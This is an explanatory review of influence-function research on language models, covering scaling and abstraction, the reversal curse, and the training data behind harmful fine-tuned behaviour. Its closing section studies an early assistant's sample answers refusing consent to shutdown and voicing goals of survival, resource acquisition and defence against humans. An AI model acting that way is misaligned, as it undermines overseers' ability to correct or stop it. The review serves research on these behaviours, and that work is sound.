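When a model learns a trait such as harmfulness, no single sentence defines what it has learned. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that an influence score based on one example reply is therefore too sensitive to the reply's other contents. They fine-tuned open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on data that was half normal and half harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

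In one example, a user asked how to get revenge, and the fine-tuned model encouraged violence and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. The researchers grouped the training examples by topic and added up each group's influence. With ordinary influence scores, the top groups were about legal terms, tax relief and food. These topics have little to do with the harmful trait, and some match the side topics in the reply.

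Their alternative replaces the log-probability of the reply with a measure of the trait inside the model:

$$f_v(\theta) = v^\top a(x, \theta)$$

The vector $a(x,\theta)$ is the model's activations at one layer for the text $x$, and $v$ is a direction in activation space that represents a trait such as "evil". The rest of the influence calculation, including the use of EK-FAC, is unchanged. For the revenge query, the top groups were now about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of their influence came from the harmful half of the data.

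The contrast between the two lists comes from a single query. When Kowal and colleagues retrained the models without the examples that ordinary influence scores ranked highest, the models became less harmful, though usually by less than with the new method. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could produce a model more "evil" than one trained on the full mixture. The unpromising topics listed for one query therefore don't show that the scores missed the data responsible for the behaviour.

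Half the examples in these experiments were harmful by design, so finding them was far easier than finding a few relevant passages among millions. On a set of ordinary assistant conversations, where only 2 to 3 per cent of the data was toxic, the two influence methods performed about equally. A much faster method that used no gradients did best on this set. It ranked each example by the model's internal activity along the "evil" direction.

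### Surface features at one size and abstract themes at another

Sindlinger and colleagues cite the 2023 study for two claims that seem to conflict. They describe its influence signal as driven by surface features, but in their limitations section they cite it as evidence that influence functions find more abstract structures at larger scale.

The claim that top-ranked documents match a query on surface features fits the smallest model in the study, where the top 20 documents for the shutdown query all shared short strings of tokens with it. It also fits the finding that documents lose influence when key phrases change order. The claim that the matches are abstract is based on the top-ranked documents for larger models, especially the one with 52 billion parameters. Treating surface matching as the study's general result leaves out its main finding about model size.

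Neither claim is based on retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues did remove text in their experiments, but their largest model had less than half as many parameters as the smallest in the 2023 study. Their results can support the description of small models, where most recovered sentences repeated a word from the query, but they can't show what happens at 52 billion parameters.

They do see a hint of growing abstraction in their own data. For reflexives, the models trained on more text had a smaller share of top sentences with the target property and drew on a wider range of related sentences. But the second model got these queries wrong despite training on such sentences, so the shift could also mean that the scores became worse at finding the text that mattered.

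## Does abstraction grow with model size, or does the method make it seem so?

The claim that abstraction grows with model size rests on ranked lists that Grosse and colleagues compared across four models. The lists may differ because larger models really do generalize more abstractly, but they could also differ because the approximations work differently at different sizes or because of how the researchers chose their examples. The table gives the main alternative explanations and what the study did about each.

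| Possible cause of the trend | What the 2023 study did about it |
|---|---|
| Chance differences between training runs | Used one trained model per size |
| Readers finding the relation they expect | Hired crowdworkers to describe documents, but used no numerical measure of abstraction |
| Choice of examples | Displayed some documents from ranks two to four and said so |
| The filter for influence that falls on a few tokens | Used one cutoff for all models and did not test how it affects the trend |
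| EK-FAC working differently in larger models | Compared it with the PBRF only up to 810 million parameters |
| An extra approximation for the largest model | Measured its error only in the 810-million-parameter model |
| Damping | Used the same rule at every size |
| Answers that surprise small models more | Did not examine this |

With only one model per size, a difference between sizes could come from variation between training runs. Adding queries doesn't solve this, because every query is run on the same four models. Even if size had no effect, four models would fall in the expected order by chance one time in 24. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the contrast between the smallest model and the largest, which has 64 times as many parameters and can do far more. It is a bigger concern when interpreting the differences between adjacent sizes.

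### The choice of examples

Grosse and colleagues chose the second-ranked document for the clips problem, the third-ranked one for binary search, and the fourth-ranked one for the paperclip plan as examples for the 52-billion-parameter model. They also print the documents that ranked higher, so readers can check what they left out.

In the paperclip query, an assistant is asked to think like a superintelligent agent and proposes a plan that includes defending its factory against attempts to shut it down. The fourth-ranked document is about machines becoming self-aware and hiding their abilities from humans, and doesn't mention paperclips. The top document reviews a computer game about making paperclips, and the fifth describes an AI that turns every atom in the universe into them. Both share the query's theme and its most distinctive word. Using the fourth document as the example therefore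 makes the large model's list look less dependent on shared words than it is. The second and third documents, on the simulation argument and on abolishing suffering, don't mention paperclips either, but they are more loosely connected to the plan.

For the smallest model, some of the choices about which documents to display also sharpen the contrast. The document shown for binary search repeats single letters, but Grosse and colleagues note that the model's top 100 also include real code, although it is less closely related to the query. The choice for the clips problem weakens the contrast, because Grosse and colleagues skipped five documents that only repeat meaningless tokens, one with a score of 1.089, and displayed a legal text that at least contains the word "clips" in ordinary sentences.

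The researchers also filtered out documents whose influence fell almost entirely on a few tokens. If $a_t$ is the part of a document's score that comes from token $t$, the filter calculates

$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert_2}{\lVert a \rVert_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t |a_t|}$$

and discards the document if the result is above 2/3. The ratio is 1 when all the influence falls on one token, and $1/\sqrt{k}$ when $k$ tokens share it equally. Two tokens give 0.71, so the filter removes the document. Three give 0.58, so a match on a phrase such as "as long as" can stay in the list. A document can also pass by repeating one word many times. The example for the paperclip query at 810 million parameters consists of the word "paper" over and over.

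This filter removes some documents with surface overlap at every model size. It could create the trend only if it removed more of them from the large model's lists than from the small model's. The number removed at each size would show whether it did, but the researchers don't report this for the full lists. The filter is probably not the main cause, because its cutoff is lenient and the small model's lists are still full of surface matches after filtering.

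### Who decides what counts as abstract

Without a measure of abstraction, whether a match counts as abstract depends on the reader. In a smaller search of 100,000 documents on the 810-million-parameter model, the top document for the shutdown query was a talk about the 300 Spartans, who went into battle knowing they would not return. Grosse and colleagues describe this match as token overlap because the talk contains the phrase "as long as possible". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they count a story about a man facing death in the desert as an abstract match. A reader who did not know which model each text came from could easily say both are about facing death.

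The researchers had some evidence beyond the texts, since they could see which tokens the influence came from. They note, for example, that the small model's document about remixing a Nickelback song could be read as sarcastic, which would suit a query that asks for false answers. But the document's influence falls mostly on the words it shares with the query.

Token scores could also provide a simple measure. For each document, one could calculate the share of influence that comes from tokens that also occur in the query:

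$$S(z) = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{shared}} |a_t|}{\sum_t |a_t|}$$

If larger models rely less on surface overlap, the average of $S$ over the top 100 documents should fall as models grow. Someone would still have to judge whether those documents are relevant, because a completely irrelevant document would also have a low $S$.

The token scores are also imprecise, since the gradient at one token carries information from the rest of the passage. For a document on the composition of water, the usual method gives a high score to the word "of". A calculation that estimates the effect of erasing tokens picks out "water" and "hydrogen" instead. The researchers could have avoided this problem with a cruder measure, the average TF-IDF rating of the top 100 documents at each model size. They had already used these ratings to preselect documents.

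### Did the approximations change with size?

The 52-billion-parameter model needed an approximation that the smaller models did not. Grosse and colleagues split each of the two small matrices that EK-FAC uses for a layer into two blocks and ignored correlations between the blocks, which halves the storage required.

They tested the split on the 810-million-parameter model with five queries, and the scores stayed close to those from the full method. So the split probably didn't turn phrase matches into thematic ones. But the correlation over many documents can be high even if the top of the list changes. A more direct check would have been to rerun the small model's scan with split matrices and see whether its top documents looked more abstract.

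Even with the same model, the top-ranked documents can change greatly when the method ignores curvature, as the gradient dot product does. In the search of 100,000 documents, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 documents for the inflation query contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation". Only 10 of the dot product's top 50 did, and its top document was a glossary of terms for damaged cars. For the shutdown query, the dot product ranked instructions for a craft project first.

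This comparison covers only the smallest model, so it doesn't test the trend. However, it makes it less likely that the trend appears because EK-FAC becomes much less accurate in larger models. That loss of accuracy would probably make their lists drift towards unrelated texts, as lists do without curvature correction, but most of the large model's lists are on topic.

EK-FAC might instead work better in larger models, and its error might hide abstract matches in small ones. But the small model's lists repeatedly match the same phrases, which doesn't look like random error, and the scores at this size agree well with the PBRF.

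Damping is harder to rule out. The researchers set it to a tenth of each layer's mean curvature, so if a larger model had ten times the curvature in every direction, it would also have ten times the damping. Every score would then be a tenth as large, and the ranking would stay the same. But the ranking can change if the larger model's curvature is distributed differently across directions.

In a layer with 100 directions and a mean curvature of 1, the damping would be 0.1. If every direction has a curvature of 1, each keeps 91 per cent of its undamped effect. If one direction instead has a curvature of 99.01 and the others have 0.01, the mean is still 1, but the 99 flat directions keep only 9 per cent. Heavier damping moves the scores towards a gradient dot product. To explain the trend, it would have to make the lists more relevant, but the comparison on the small model suggests that it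 does the opposite. Repeating the scans with several damping values would answer the question better than this indirect argument.

The change in the trade query's matches from a shared phrase to a shared subject may also reflect a shift in which layers contribute most. In the largest model, the middle layers give the most abstract matches. In the 810-million-parameter model, influence for most role-playing queries came from the middle layers, as in the largest model, but the trade and superintelligence queries were exceptions.

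That shift could reflect a real difference in how the two models work. Or the small model's middle layers might contain the thematic connection too, but phrase matches from other layers outweigh it in the total score. Separate rankings for each group of layers in the small model would distinguish between these possibilities, but Grosse and colleagues show such rankings only for the 52-billion-parameter model.

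### Could the answers have surprised the small model more?

A larger assistant wrote the answer that names Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister, so a small model may assign some of the answer's words very low probability. Those words may then account for more of the small model's gradient and raise the influence scores of documents that contain them. This is another possible explanation for the trend, which Grosse and colleagues neither propose nor test.

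To see how, consider one token of the answer. The model gives every token $j$ in its vocabulary a raw score $y_j$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities $p_j$. If $c$ is the token that actually comes next, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial y_j} = \mathbb{1}[j = c] - p_j$$

For the correct token, the gradient is $1 - p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient is 0.1 when the probability is 0.9, and 0.99 when the probability is 0.01. Unexpected tokens therefore contribute much more to the query's gradient, and to the training document's gradient as well. If the model gives the name "Nickelback" a low probability in both texts, both gradients contain a large component that raises the probability of that name, and their product can be large.

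The published scores partly fit this idea. For the Bieber answer, the document shown for the smallest model scores 27 times as high as the one shown for the largest. The ratio is about 5 for the trade query, which has no unusual names, and only about 2 for the inflation query, where the answer is a standard phrase.

But surprise alone probably can't explain a ratio of 27. The score multiplies the two gradients, so each would have to shrink by a factor of about five. A name with a probability of 5 per cent in the small model would need about 81 per cent in the large one. It's hard to believe that any model would give "Nickelback" such a high probability at that point in an improvised joke, although it might well predict the later parts of the name from the beginning. The documents displayed for the two model sizes are also different texts.

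The crowdworker tables include the medium-sized model and give further reason for doubt. These are the highest scores they list for two queries, one about a bullet without gravity and one about who brought the Ring to Mount Doom:

| Query | 810 million | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| bullet | 0.366 | 0.454 | 0.061 |
| mount_doom | 0.409 | 0.715 | 0.119 |

Here, scores rise before they fall as models get larger. If scores mainly measured how much the answer surprised the model, they should fall with each increase in model size, because larger models usually predict text better. The magnitude of a score therefore can't be used to measure that surprise.

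The effect on the ranking, which matters more for the trend, could also go either way. Suppose an answer contains ten ordinary tokens and one rare name, and we use $1 - p$ as a rough weight for each token, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. A small model gives each ordinary token a probability of 0.5 and the name 0.01, so the name has 17 per cent of the total weight. If a large model gives every token 0.6, the name's share falls to 9 per cent. But if it gives each ordinary token 0.8 and the name only 0.1, the share rises to 31 per cent. The hypothesis explains the trend only if larger models improve especially on rare words.

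That may happen when understanding the situation makes a rare word likely. For example, a model that recognizes the false answer as a parody of Canadian life may give a Canadian band's name a higher probability. Grosse and colleagues write that for some of the more sophisticated abilities, sensible patterns of influence appear only in the largest models. We would expect this if learning the answer's words is the only way a model without the ability can become more likely to give that answer.

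For the inflation query, the influential documents are similar at both model sizes. This may be because the small model also knows the answer, or because a simple fact doesn't require an abstract match. The result therefore doesn't establish whether abstraction grows with model size or only appears to.

Researchers could start by comparing the log-probability of each answer under the four models. They could also choose answers to which all four assign similar probabilities, or let each model write its own. For the Bieber query, they could score the answer without the tokens in "Nickelback" and "ball-in-a-cup". If parodies then rose to the top of the small model's list, it would mean that the small model also has the abstract connection and that the rare words had hidden it.

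Even if the hypothesis is correct, the small model's scores could still be right, because training on one more text about Nickelback might make this answer more likely. But the trend across model sizes would then reflect which parts of an answer each model has trouble predicting, as well as how it generalizes.

### The evidence from crowdworkers and translation

The crowdworker study is the best protection against selective examples, because the workers read the top six documents of each list without knowing the model size. But they described each document in their own words and did not rate how abstractly it related to the query. The tables give only one description per document, so we can't tell whether two workers would agree. The tables also include no randomly chosen documents, so we can't tell how often people find a connection that isn't there.

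The fact that most of the documents were relevant is therefore weak evidence about the trend, because a relevant document can match the query word for word. For the Mount Doom query, for example, all six documents concern *The Lord of the Rings* at both 810 million and 52 billion parameters. At 6.4 billion, one is about sports injuries and mentions a "Mount Doom Merryman", and another describes a baseball league with teams named after places in Middle-earth. Relevance also dips at 6.4 billion for the bullet query. With only one model of this size, nobody can tell whether the dip comes from the size or from that particular training run.

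The same article on the meaning of Frodo's quest appears to rank second for the smallest model and third for the medium one, since the two descriptions are identical. Each scan covered at least 10 million documents, so two unrelated rankings would almost never share a document in their top six. The same document can therefore rank near the top for both models, at least for a simple fact.

The translation test, which doesn't require anyone to judge a theme, is evidence that the surprise hypothesis isn't a complete explanation. Answers in Korean or Turkish are probably at least as surprising to the smallest model as the English originals, yet the English documents had almost no influence on them. If surprise alone were enough to produce high scores, those documents should have scored high for the translated answers too.

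Greater transfer between languages in larger models is a form of abstraction, but it doesn't show that other forms also increase with model size. A model could learn to connect the same fact in two languages without connecting a plea by a spaceship's computer to an assistant's refusal to be shut down.

### Results from other models

Studies of open models and public data provide some related evidence, but they address different questions. Sindlinger and colleagues, who scored sentences with the Bergson software library, conclude that both the share of top-ranked sentences that are relevant and the kind of relevance vary with the property tested, the scale of the model and the scoring method. This makes it plausible that scale matters, but their comparison does not separate model size from the amount of training text. Their three smaller models differ mainly in how much text they were trained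 on, while the fourth is larger and was also trained on more text.

The model's ability changes as well. With 68 million tokens of training text, their model chose the right sentence for negative polarity items such as *anymore* in 34 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With 5.6 billion tokens, it reached 86 per cent. The weaker model hadn't learned the rule, so a list for that model can't show how the rule is learned. The 2023 study has the same problem when it scores the smallest model on answers that model may be unable to produce.

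The removal design of Sindlinger and colleagues also suits concrete properties better than abstract ones. It requires that a filter can find the property and that the model learns it from particular examples. They acknowledge that a model may instead acquire a property by combining many examples, in which case no set of removed examples fully isolates it. Models likely acquire abstract relations, such as the theme of wanting to survive, in this way.

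Bao and colleagues applied EK-FAC to dolly-v2-3b, an open model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their method can trace a fine-tuned model's own answers to its own pretraining data, which would avoid the mismatch between a large assistant's answer and a smaller model's gradients. Up to its sign and a constant factor, the score is

$$\nabla f(\theta^{\text{ft}})^\top\,(H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I)^{-1}\, H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m, \theta^{\text{pt}})$$

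The labels pt and ft stand for the pretrained and fine-tuned models. Read from right to left, the formula estimates how a document shifts the pretrained parameters, how much of that shift remains after fine-tuning, and how the remainder changes the answer. The constant $\alpha$ penalizes moving away from the pretrained parameters. For example, with one parameter, a fine-tuning curvature of 3 and $\alpha = 1$, a quarter of the shift remains. Fine-tuning usually includes no such penalty, but Bao and colleagues add it afterwards to connect the two models.

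They report that this score does better than the ordinary one on their fact-tracing benchmark. However, their examples all come from one model, dolly-v2-3b, so they can't show whether abstraction grows with model size. To save compute, they also scored only documents similar in meaning to the query. This favours documents on the same theme before any influence score is computed, just as filtering by TF-IDF favours documents that share words with the query.

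The size trend that Chang and colleagues found concerns only passages that state a fact. Open models now make a closer replication feasible, since Heo and colleagues have computed EK-FAC rankings for several sizes of OLMo 2. A replication could score the same documents for every model, use answers to which each model assigns about equal probability, and measure shared words as well as relevance. It could also include several training runs at the smaller sizes.

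Training models on changed data would be a stronger test, provided that texts sharing only a theme with the query were removed separately from texts sharing only its phrases. If the size trend describes how models learn, removing the texts that share a theme should change the large model's answers more than the small one's, and removing the texts that share phrases should matter more for the small model. Removing both kinds together could hide this difference. For example, removing all source code would make both models worse at programming, even if the small one had learned mostly from matching lines and the large one from similar algorithms. Small and large models could therefore improve and decline together as their training data changed without contradicting the trend.

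## The word-order finding and the training experiments that reproduced it

Grosse and colleagues found that, by their influence scores, a document influences a query only when phrases related to the prompt come before phrases related to the completion. Training experiments have produced a closely similar result.

They noticed this in the list for the prompt "The first President of the United States was", with the completion "George Washington". They report that the top documents consistently contain a phrase like the prompt followed by the name. For larger models the wording varies more, but the order stays the same. The crowdworkers' descriptions fit this less well, since by their account few of the largest model's top documents identify Washington as the first president. The list also can't show whether the model is sensitive to the order or whether people just write it that way more often.

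### Scoring invented documents in both orders

Constructed documents avoid this problem. Grosse and colleagues made up two facts. In one, a man called Zorald Pfaff was the first president of a country called Astrobia. In the other, a substance called gleem consists of hydrogenium and oxium. They wrote variants of each statement, none of them in the training set, and calculated how much influence each would have on a query about the fact. They chose invented facts so that the model would have to learn a new association, and they note that real facts gave similar patterns. These are the results for Astrobia:

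| Constructed text | Influence on the query |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the name after the description | Consistently high |
| The same without the name | Near zero |
| Changed in meaning | Reduced |
| Irrelevant | Near zero |
| Name before the description | Much lower, but above zero |
| Name first, with the description deleted | About the same as in the row above |

The last two rows matter most. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" has some influence, but it keeps that influence when the description is removed, so the text makes the name more probable in general without linking it to the office. The paper's abstract reports that influence falls to near zero when the order changes, which is accurate only after subtracting the effect of the name itself. The results for the gleem fact followed the same pattern.

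The effect also appears in translation. For a query that asks the 52-billion-parameter model to translate English into Mandarin, a text with English sentences followed by their translations scores 0.116. With the order flipped it scores 0.030, and the Mandarin sentences alone score 0.020. Flipping the order therefore reduces influence by a factor of about four in this example, though Grosse and colleagues write that the reduction is at least a factor of ten. If we subtract the 0.020 that the Mandarin scores alone, the fall is from 0.096 to 0.010, which is close to their figure. They found the same trend at other model sizes.

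### Why order could matter

Let $n$ be the name and $d$ the description. Because a language model predicts each token from the ones before it, training on a text with the name first raises

$$\log p(n) + \log p(d \mid n)$$

while the query measures $\log p(n \mid d)$. The first term explains the influence that remains after the flip. The second trains the model to produce the description from the name, which is the wrong direction for the query.

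Someone with consistent beliefs would still learn from the second term, because of Bayes' rule:

$$p(n \mid d) = \frac{p(n)\,p(d \mid n)}{p(d)}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely people, and the description fits each with probability 0.001. Learning that it fits Pfaff with probability 0.5 should raise the probability that a person who fits the description is Pfaff from 0.1 per cent to about 33 per cent. But next-token training doesn't force a network to keep its predictions from name to description consistent with its predictions from description to name.

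Grosse and colleagues suggest a mechanism for the word-order effect. The lower layers process the words the model has already read, and the upper layers work out the details of the words it is about to predict. When the name comes first, training changes how the lower layers represent Pfaff and how the upper layers predict the office. The query reverses the order, so the model has to represent the office in the lower layers and predict Pfaff in the upper ones. The layers share no weights, so changing a representation in the lower layers doesn't directly change it in the upper ones, or vice versa.

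They stress that a model might still learn to generalize across word orders in full training, through nonlinear processes that influence functions miss.

### Training on facts in one order

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested almost the same thing by training models. They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities with unique descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of 30 facts always gave the name first, and a second set of 30 always gave the description first. A third set appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the models learn that such statements are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

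The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on this data and tested them with new phrasings. The largest model gave these results:

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order (%) | Accuracy in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50 per cent figure is partly due to the scoring, because a model is less likely to match a whole description exactly than a name.

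Training could have made the correct name more likely even if the model still failed to give it. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues gave the models descriptions from the name-first set and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. Both names had appeared in training, so the comparison removes the general effect of having seen a name. Grosse and colleagues controlled for a similar effect by deleting the description. Berglund and colleagues ran 12 comparisons, one for each of three training runs at four model sizes, and found no significant difference in any of them.

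With only 30 pairs per comparison, even gaps of almost 1 in average log-probability were not significant, so the test could have missed a small gain. But there is no sign of one, since the correct name was slightly less probable than the random one in 11 of the 12 runs.

It also didn't help to vary the learning rate and batch size, increase the dataset to 40,000 documents, or use the open model Llama-1 with 7 billion parameters. When the statement was in the prompt, however, GPT-3 models of every size could reverse it almost perfectly. The models could therefore make the inference, but didn't make it from facts they had learned in training.

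In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on instructions about how to answer particular questions. The models answered more than 80 per cent of the test questions correctly when the instruction gave the question before the answer, but less than 7 per cent when it gave the answer first. The researchers attribute the lower score to chance.

"The Reversal Curse" also tests real facts, but this evidence is weaker than its training experiments. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parents it had named, it could identify the child only 33 per cent of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows in which orders GPT-4 saw these names during training, and the reverse question was asked only for pairs where GPT-4 had already named the parent.

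### How the two results fit together

Berglund and colleagues say the influence results would predict that pretrained models shown facts in only one direction fail to generalize to the other, and that their first experiment confirms "a closely related prediction". They didn't set out to test influence functions. Two of them had discovered the effect during an earlier project, and they describe the 2023 influence study as contemporary with their own. So nobody had registered the prediction in advance, but the two groups reached the same result with very different methods.

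The finding was unusually easy to test. Experimenters can write two texts that give the same information in nearly the same words but in a different order. Because the facts are invented, the model can't have learned them elsewhere. A computer can check whether the model's answer is right, so nobody has to judge how abstractly two texts are related. The prediction could also have failed. If fine-tuned models had named the director from the description, the influence scores would have missed something that models learn.

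The training experiments also supported the positive half of the prediction. In the 2023 study, rewordings that preserved the original order kept their influence, and the fine-tuned models could answer newly worded prompts that followed the order they had seen in training.

The agreement is only weak evidence for EK-FAC in particular. A word search such as BM25 would rate both orders about the same, so the influence scores contain information that word overlap doesn't. But a gradient dot product might show the same contrast, because the argument from next-token prediction doesn't depend on curvature. The training experiments also tested the direction of the effect, not the size of any score, and used different models than the 2023 study did.

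Fine-tuning a finished model on a few thousand sentences is close to what the update reading describes. Berglund and colleagues also cite a study by Allen-Zhu and Li, which trained models from scratch on synthetic data and found that they completely failed to generalize in reverse. For this effect, the local estimate therefore agrees with the results of both fine-tuning and full training, at least when the data are artificial.

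Confirming that a near-zero score is right doesn't show that high scores for thematically related documents are right. The result also has no bearing on whether abstraction grows with model size. Berglund and colleagues found the same failure in models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with no improvement as size increased.

### When models do learn the reverse

Later work supports the explanation based on what the model has to predict. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) found that when small transformers are trained on a pair of tokens in only one direction, the weights for the other direction hardly change.

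In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) changed the training objective. On the celebrity facts, ordinary next-token training of Gemma-3, an open model with 4 billion parameters, left accuracy on reversed questions near zero. Accuracy rose to 45.0 per cent when each training example showed the sentence first with some words hidden and then in full. BERT, an older model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides, reached 86.4 per cent. When the researchers never hid the part of the fact that the reversed question asks for, both models' accuracy fell to zero.

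Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that even the successful models had probably learned a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, rather than one that could be read in either direction. The models' internal representations of the two were far apart, and a linear classifier found no distinctive link between them, although a nonlinear connection remains possible. Separate entries would fit the suggestion that each direction needs its own update.

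In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave each person or thing a single learned vector instead of a name made of tokens. Standard transformers then learned to reverse new facts after seeing many others in both directions, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. With names made of tokens, standard training failed. Wang and Sun suspect that a transformer doesn't connect how it represents something when reading it with how it represents the same thing when predicting it. Grosse and colleagues proposed a similar mechanism. Wang and Sun also suspect that overlapping names interfere with each other during training.

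Changing the training data can reduce the reversal curse without changing the model. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) found that training on reversed text helps, but only if names stay whole. Reversing single words or tokens improved reverse accuracy by just 2 to 3 per cent. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study with artificial knowledge graphs, accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical when the training data included both orders. Its results also indicate that the models had learned what an inverse relation is, so the failure came from word order.

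These remedies show the model text in the order it lacks. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not use such text. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on 100 invented marriages between people with ordinary first names. The data contained statements of the marriages, such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", and statements that add no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". When asked who a husband's wife was, the model was right about half the time. A model trained on the marriages alone was almost never right.

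The effect is fragile. It disappeared when the researchers used the simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice", and it was strongest when they repeated each marriage six times. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent for one-token names such as "34", but only 10 per cent for three-token names. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero during training, and ranged from 12 to 55 per cent across the values they tried. Some models learned a shortcut and answered that Bob's wife is Bob.

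Reversal failures are less severe in models that don't generate text from left to right. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that they still have these failures. According to *DiffER* (2026), one reason is that training may hide only part of a name. If "New" is hidden and "York" is visible, the model can guess "New" without using the fact.

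A model can answer a reversed question correctly without having stored the reverse association. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained a model to reason before answering. The model could propose a name, recall that person's description in the name-first order it had learned, and check whether the description matched the question. This improved accuracy on Berglund and colleagues' data, but the model still did worse than when it had the facts in its prompt.

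Some researchers question whether the failure is a mistake. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that natural sentences are rarely symmetric. For example, comparing a mental illness to a physical one means something different from the reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts only reversals that the original fact supports, such as turning "husband of" into "wife of". The invented celebrities meet this standard because each description is meant to fit one person. In any case, an objection about whether models should reverse facts does not affect the influence scores, which only had to predict whether they do.

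Ma and colleagues' result is more relevant to the scores because it resembles the exception that Grosse and colleagues left open. Training on the marriages alone doesn't teach the model the reverse, but training on them together with other sentences does, even though those sentences don't state the reverse either. Researchers could compute influence scores for two versions of the Llama model, one trained with the extra sentences and one without. In the version that learned to reverse, "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" should influence the answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" more than the name "Alice" does alone. If it didn't, the scores would fail to detect a kind of generalization that training had produced.

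## Do texts about AI cause answers that express self-preservation?

In the shutdown query, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and the assistant has to be shut down, and asks for its consent. The assistant refuses. It acknowledges that its existence depends on the experiment, but says it enjoys living and would "prefer to continue existing and learning". Grosse and colleagues concluded from their ranked lists that such answers imitate stories about AI and descriptions of how AIs behave. Other groups have since trained models on larger or smaller amounts of text about AI, which tests part of that conclusion.

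### The top documents for the refusal

For the 810-million-parameter model, the paper shows two documents that have nothing to do with machines or death. One is about Anglican churches in America, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority", and the other is about an Israeli governing coalition that "has no right to continue existing".

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the paper shows three documents. The first is the scene in which the crew is about to leave the ship's computer, Hal, behind. Hal counts down to ignition and asks why the crew can't stay. One crew member suspects that Hal is lonely and keeps a hand near the cutoff switch. In the second, a man dying of thirst in a desert faces a snake and drinks wiper fluid from a bottle in his pocket. In the third, the parts of a chronically ill person's body argue through a day of pain.

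Grosse and colleagues see a common theme in these texts, the desire to go on living, staying or operating before a possible farewell or death. They find the desert story striking because it is a human who shows the survival instinct. But the texts fit this theme less closely than the summary suggests. In the passage they show, nobody asks Hal to consent to a shutdown, and Hal carries on with the countdown. In the third text, Depression wonders whether the body can "just stop breathing", which is nearly the opposite of the wish expressed in the assistant's answer, although the narrator adds that they always make it through.

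The third document also came from the separate search with the TF-IDF filter, which favours documents that share words with the query, so it is weaker evidence of an abstract match.

### Superintelligence and paperclips

In the superintelligent query, a user asks the assistant about its goals, and the assistant answers that it wants to become superintelligent, acquire as many resources as possible, survive, and defend itself against humans and "other hostile agents". In the paperclips query, the assistant plans to defend its factory and keep producing until resources run out. This early version of the assistant gave such answers in many situations, often with a disclaimer that the behaviour was unrealistic or unethical.

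For the superintelligent query, the document shown for the 52-billion-parameter model is an essay on AI risk. It argues that a robot told only to fetch coffee would disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if it is dead. The paperclips query alludes to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips at humanity's expense. Grosse and colleagues write that the top documents for both queries consist almost entirely of articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI, but that description clearly fits only two of the five documents they print for the paperclips query.

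For the 810-million-parameter model, the superintelligent query brings up jumbled text about servers for the computer game Minecraft. One sentence gives the aim as gathering resources, surviving and defending yourself against "other hostile players". Grosse and colleagues treat this as a match on phrases. But the game's goals are nearly the same as the assistant's, so it's unclear whether the words or the goals produced the score.

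### Imitation or planning

Grosse and colleagues describe a range of ways a model could produce such answers. At one extreme, it might stitch together phrases without regard to their meaning. At the other, it might simulate a character in psychological detail or work out how it could best reach its goals. In between, it may have learned how certain kinds of characters tend to behave without understanding why.

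The researchers argue that the answers come from imitation at an abstract level. For the largest model, the most influential documents contain examples or descriptions of similar behaviour, and the researchers found no sign that the assistant had copied whole sentences. If the answers came from planning, they would expect documents about complex plans near the top of the ranking, and they saw none there. They call this weak evidence against planning, because a planning ability could draw on so many documents that none stands out. They see no need to assume more than imitation, since it is the simpler explanation and fits what they saw.

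The absence of these documents is even weaker evidence than this suggests, because influence functions probably don't capture the formation of complex circuits. If a planning ability develops that way, the scores could miss the documents that helped build it.

The two explanations also overlap. The coffee-robot essay explains why a machine with a goal would protect itself. A model could repeat that conclusion as something AIs are known to say, or it could use the argument to work out what to do in a new situation. The essay could rank near the top in either case. One could tell these apart by testing the model in situations that look nothing like stories about AI but where self-preservation would help with its task.

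### What fine-tuning had to work with

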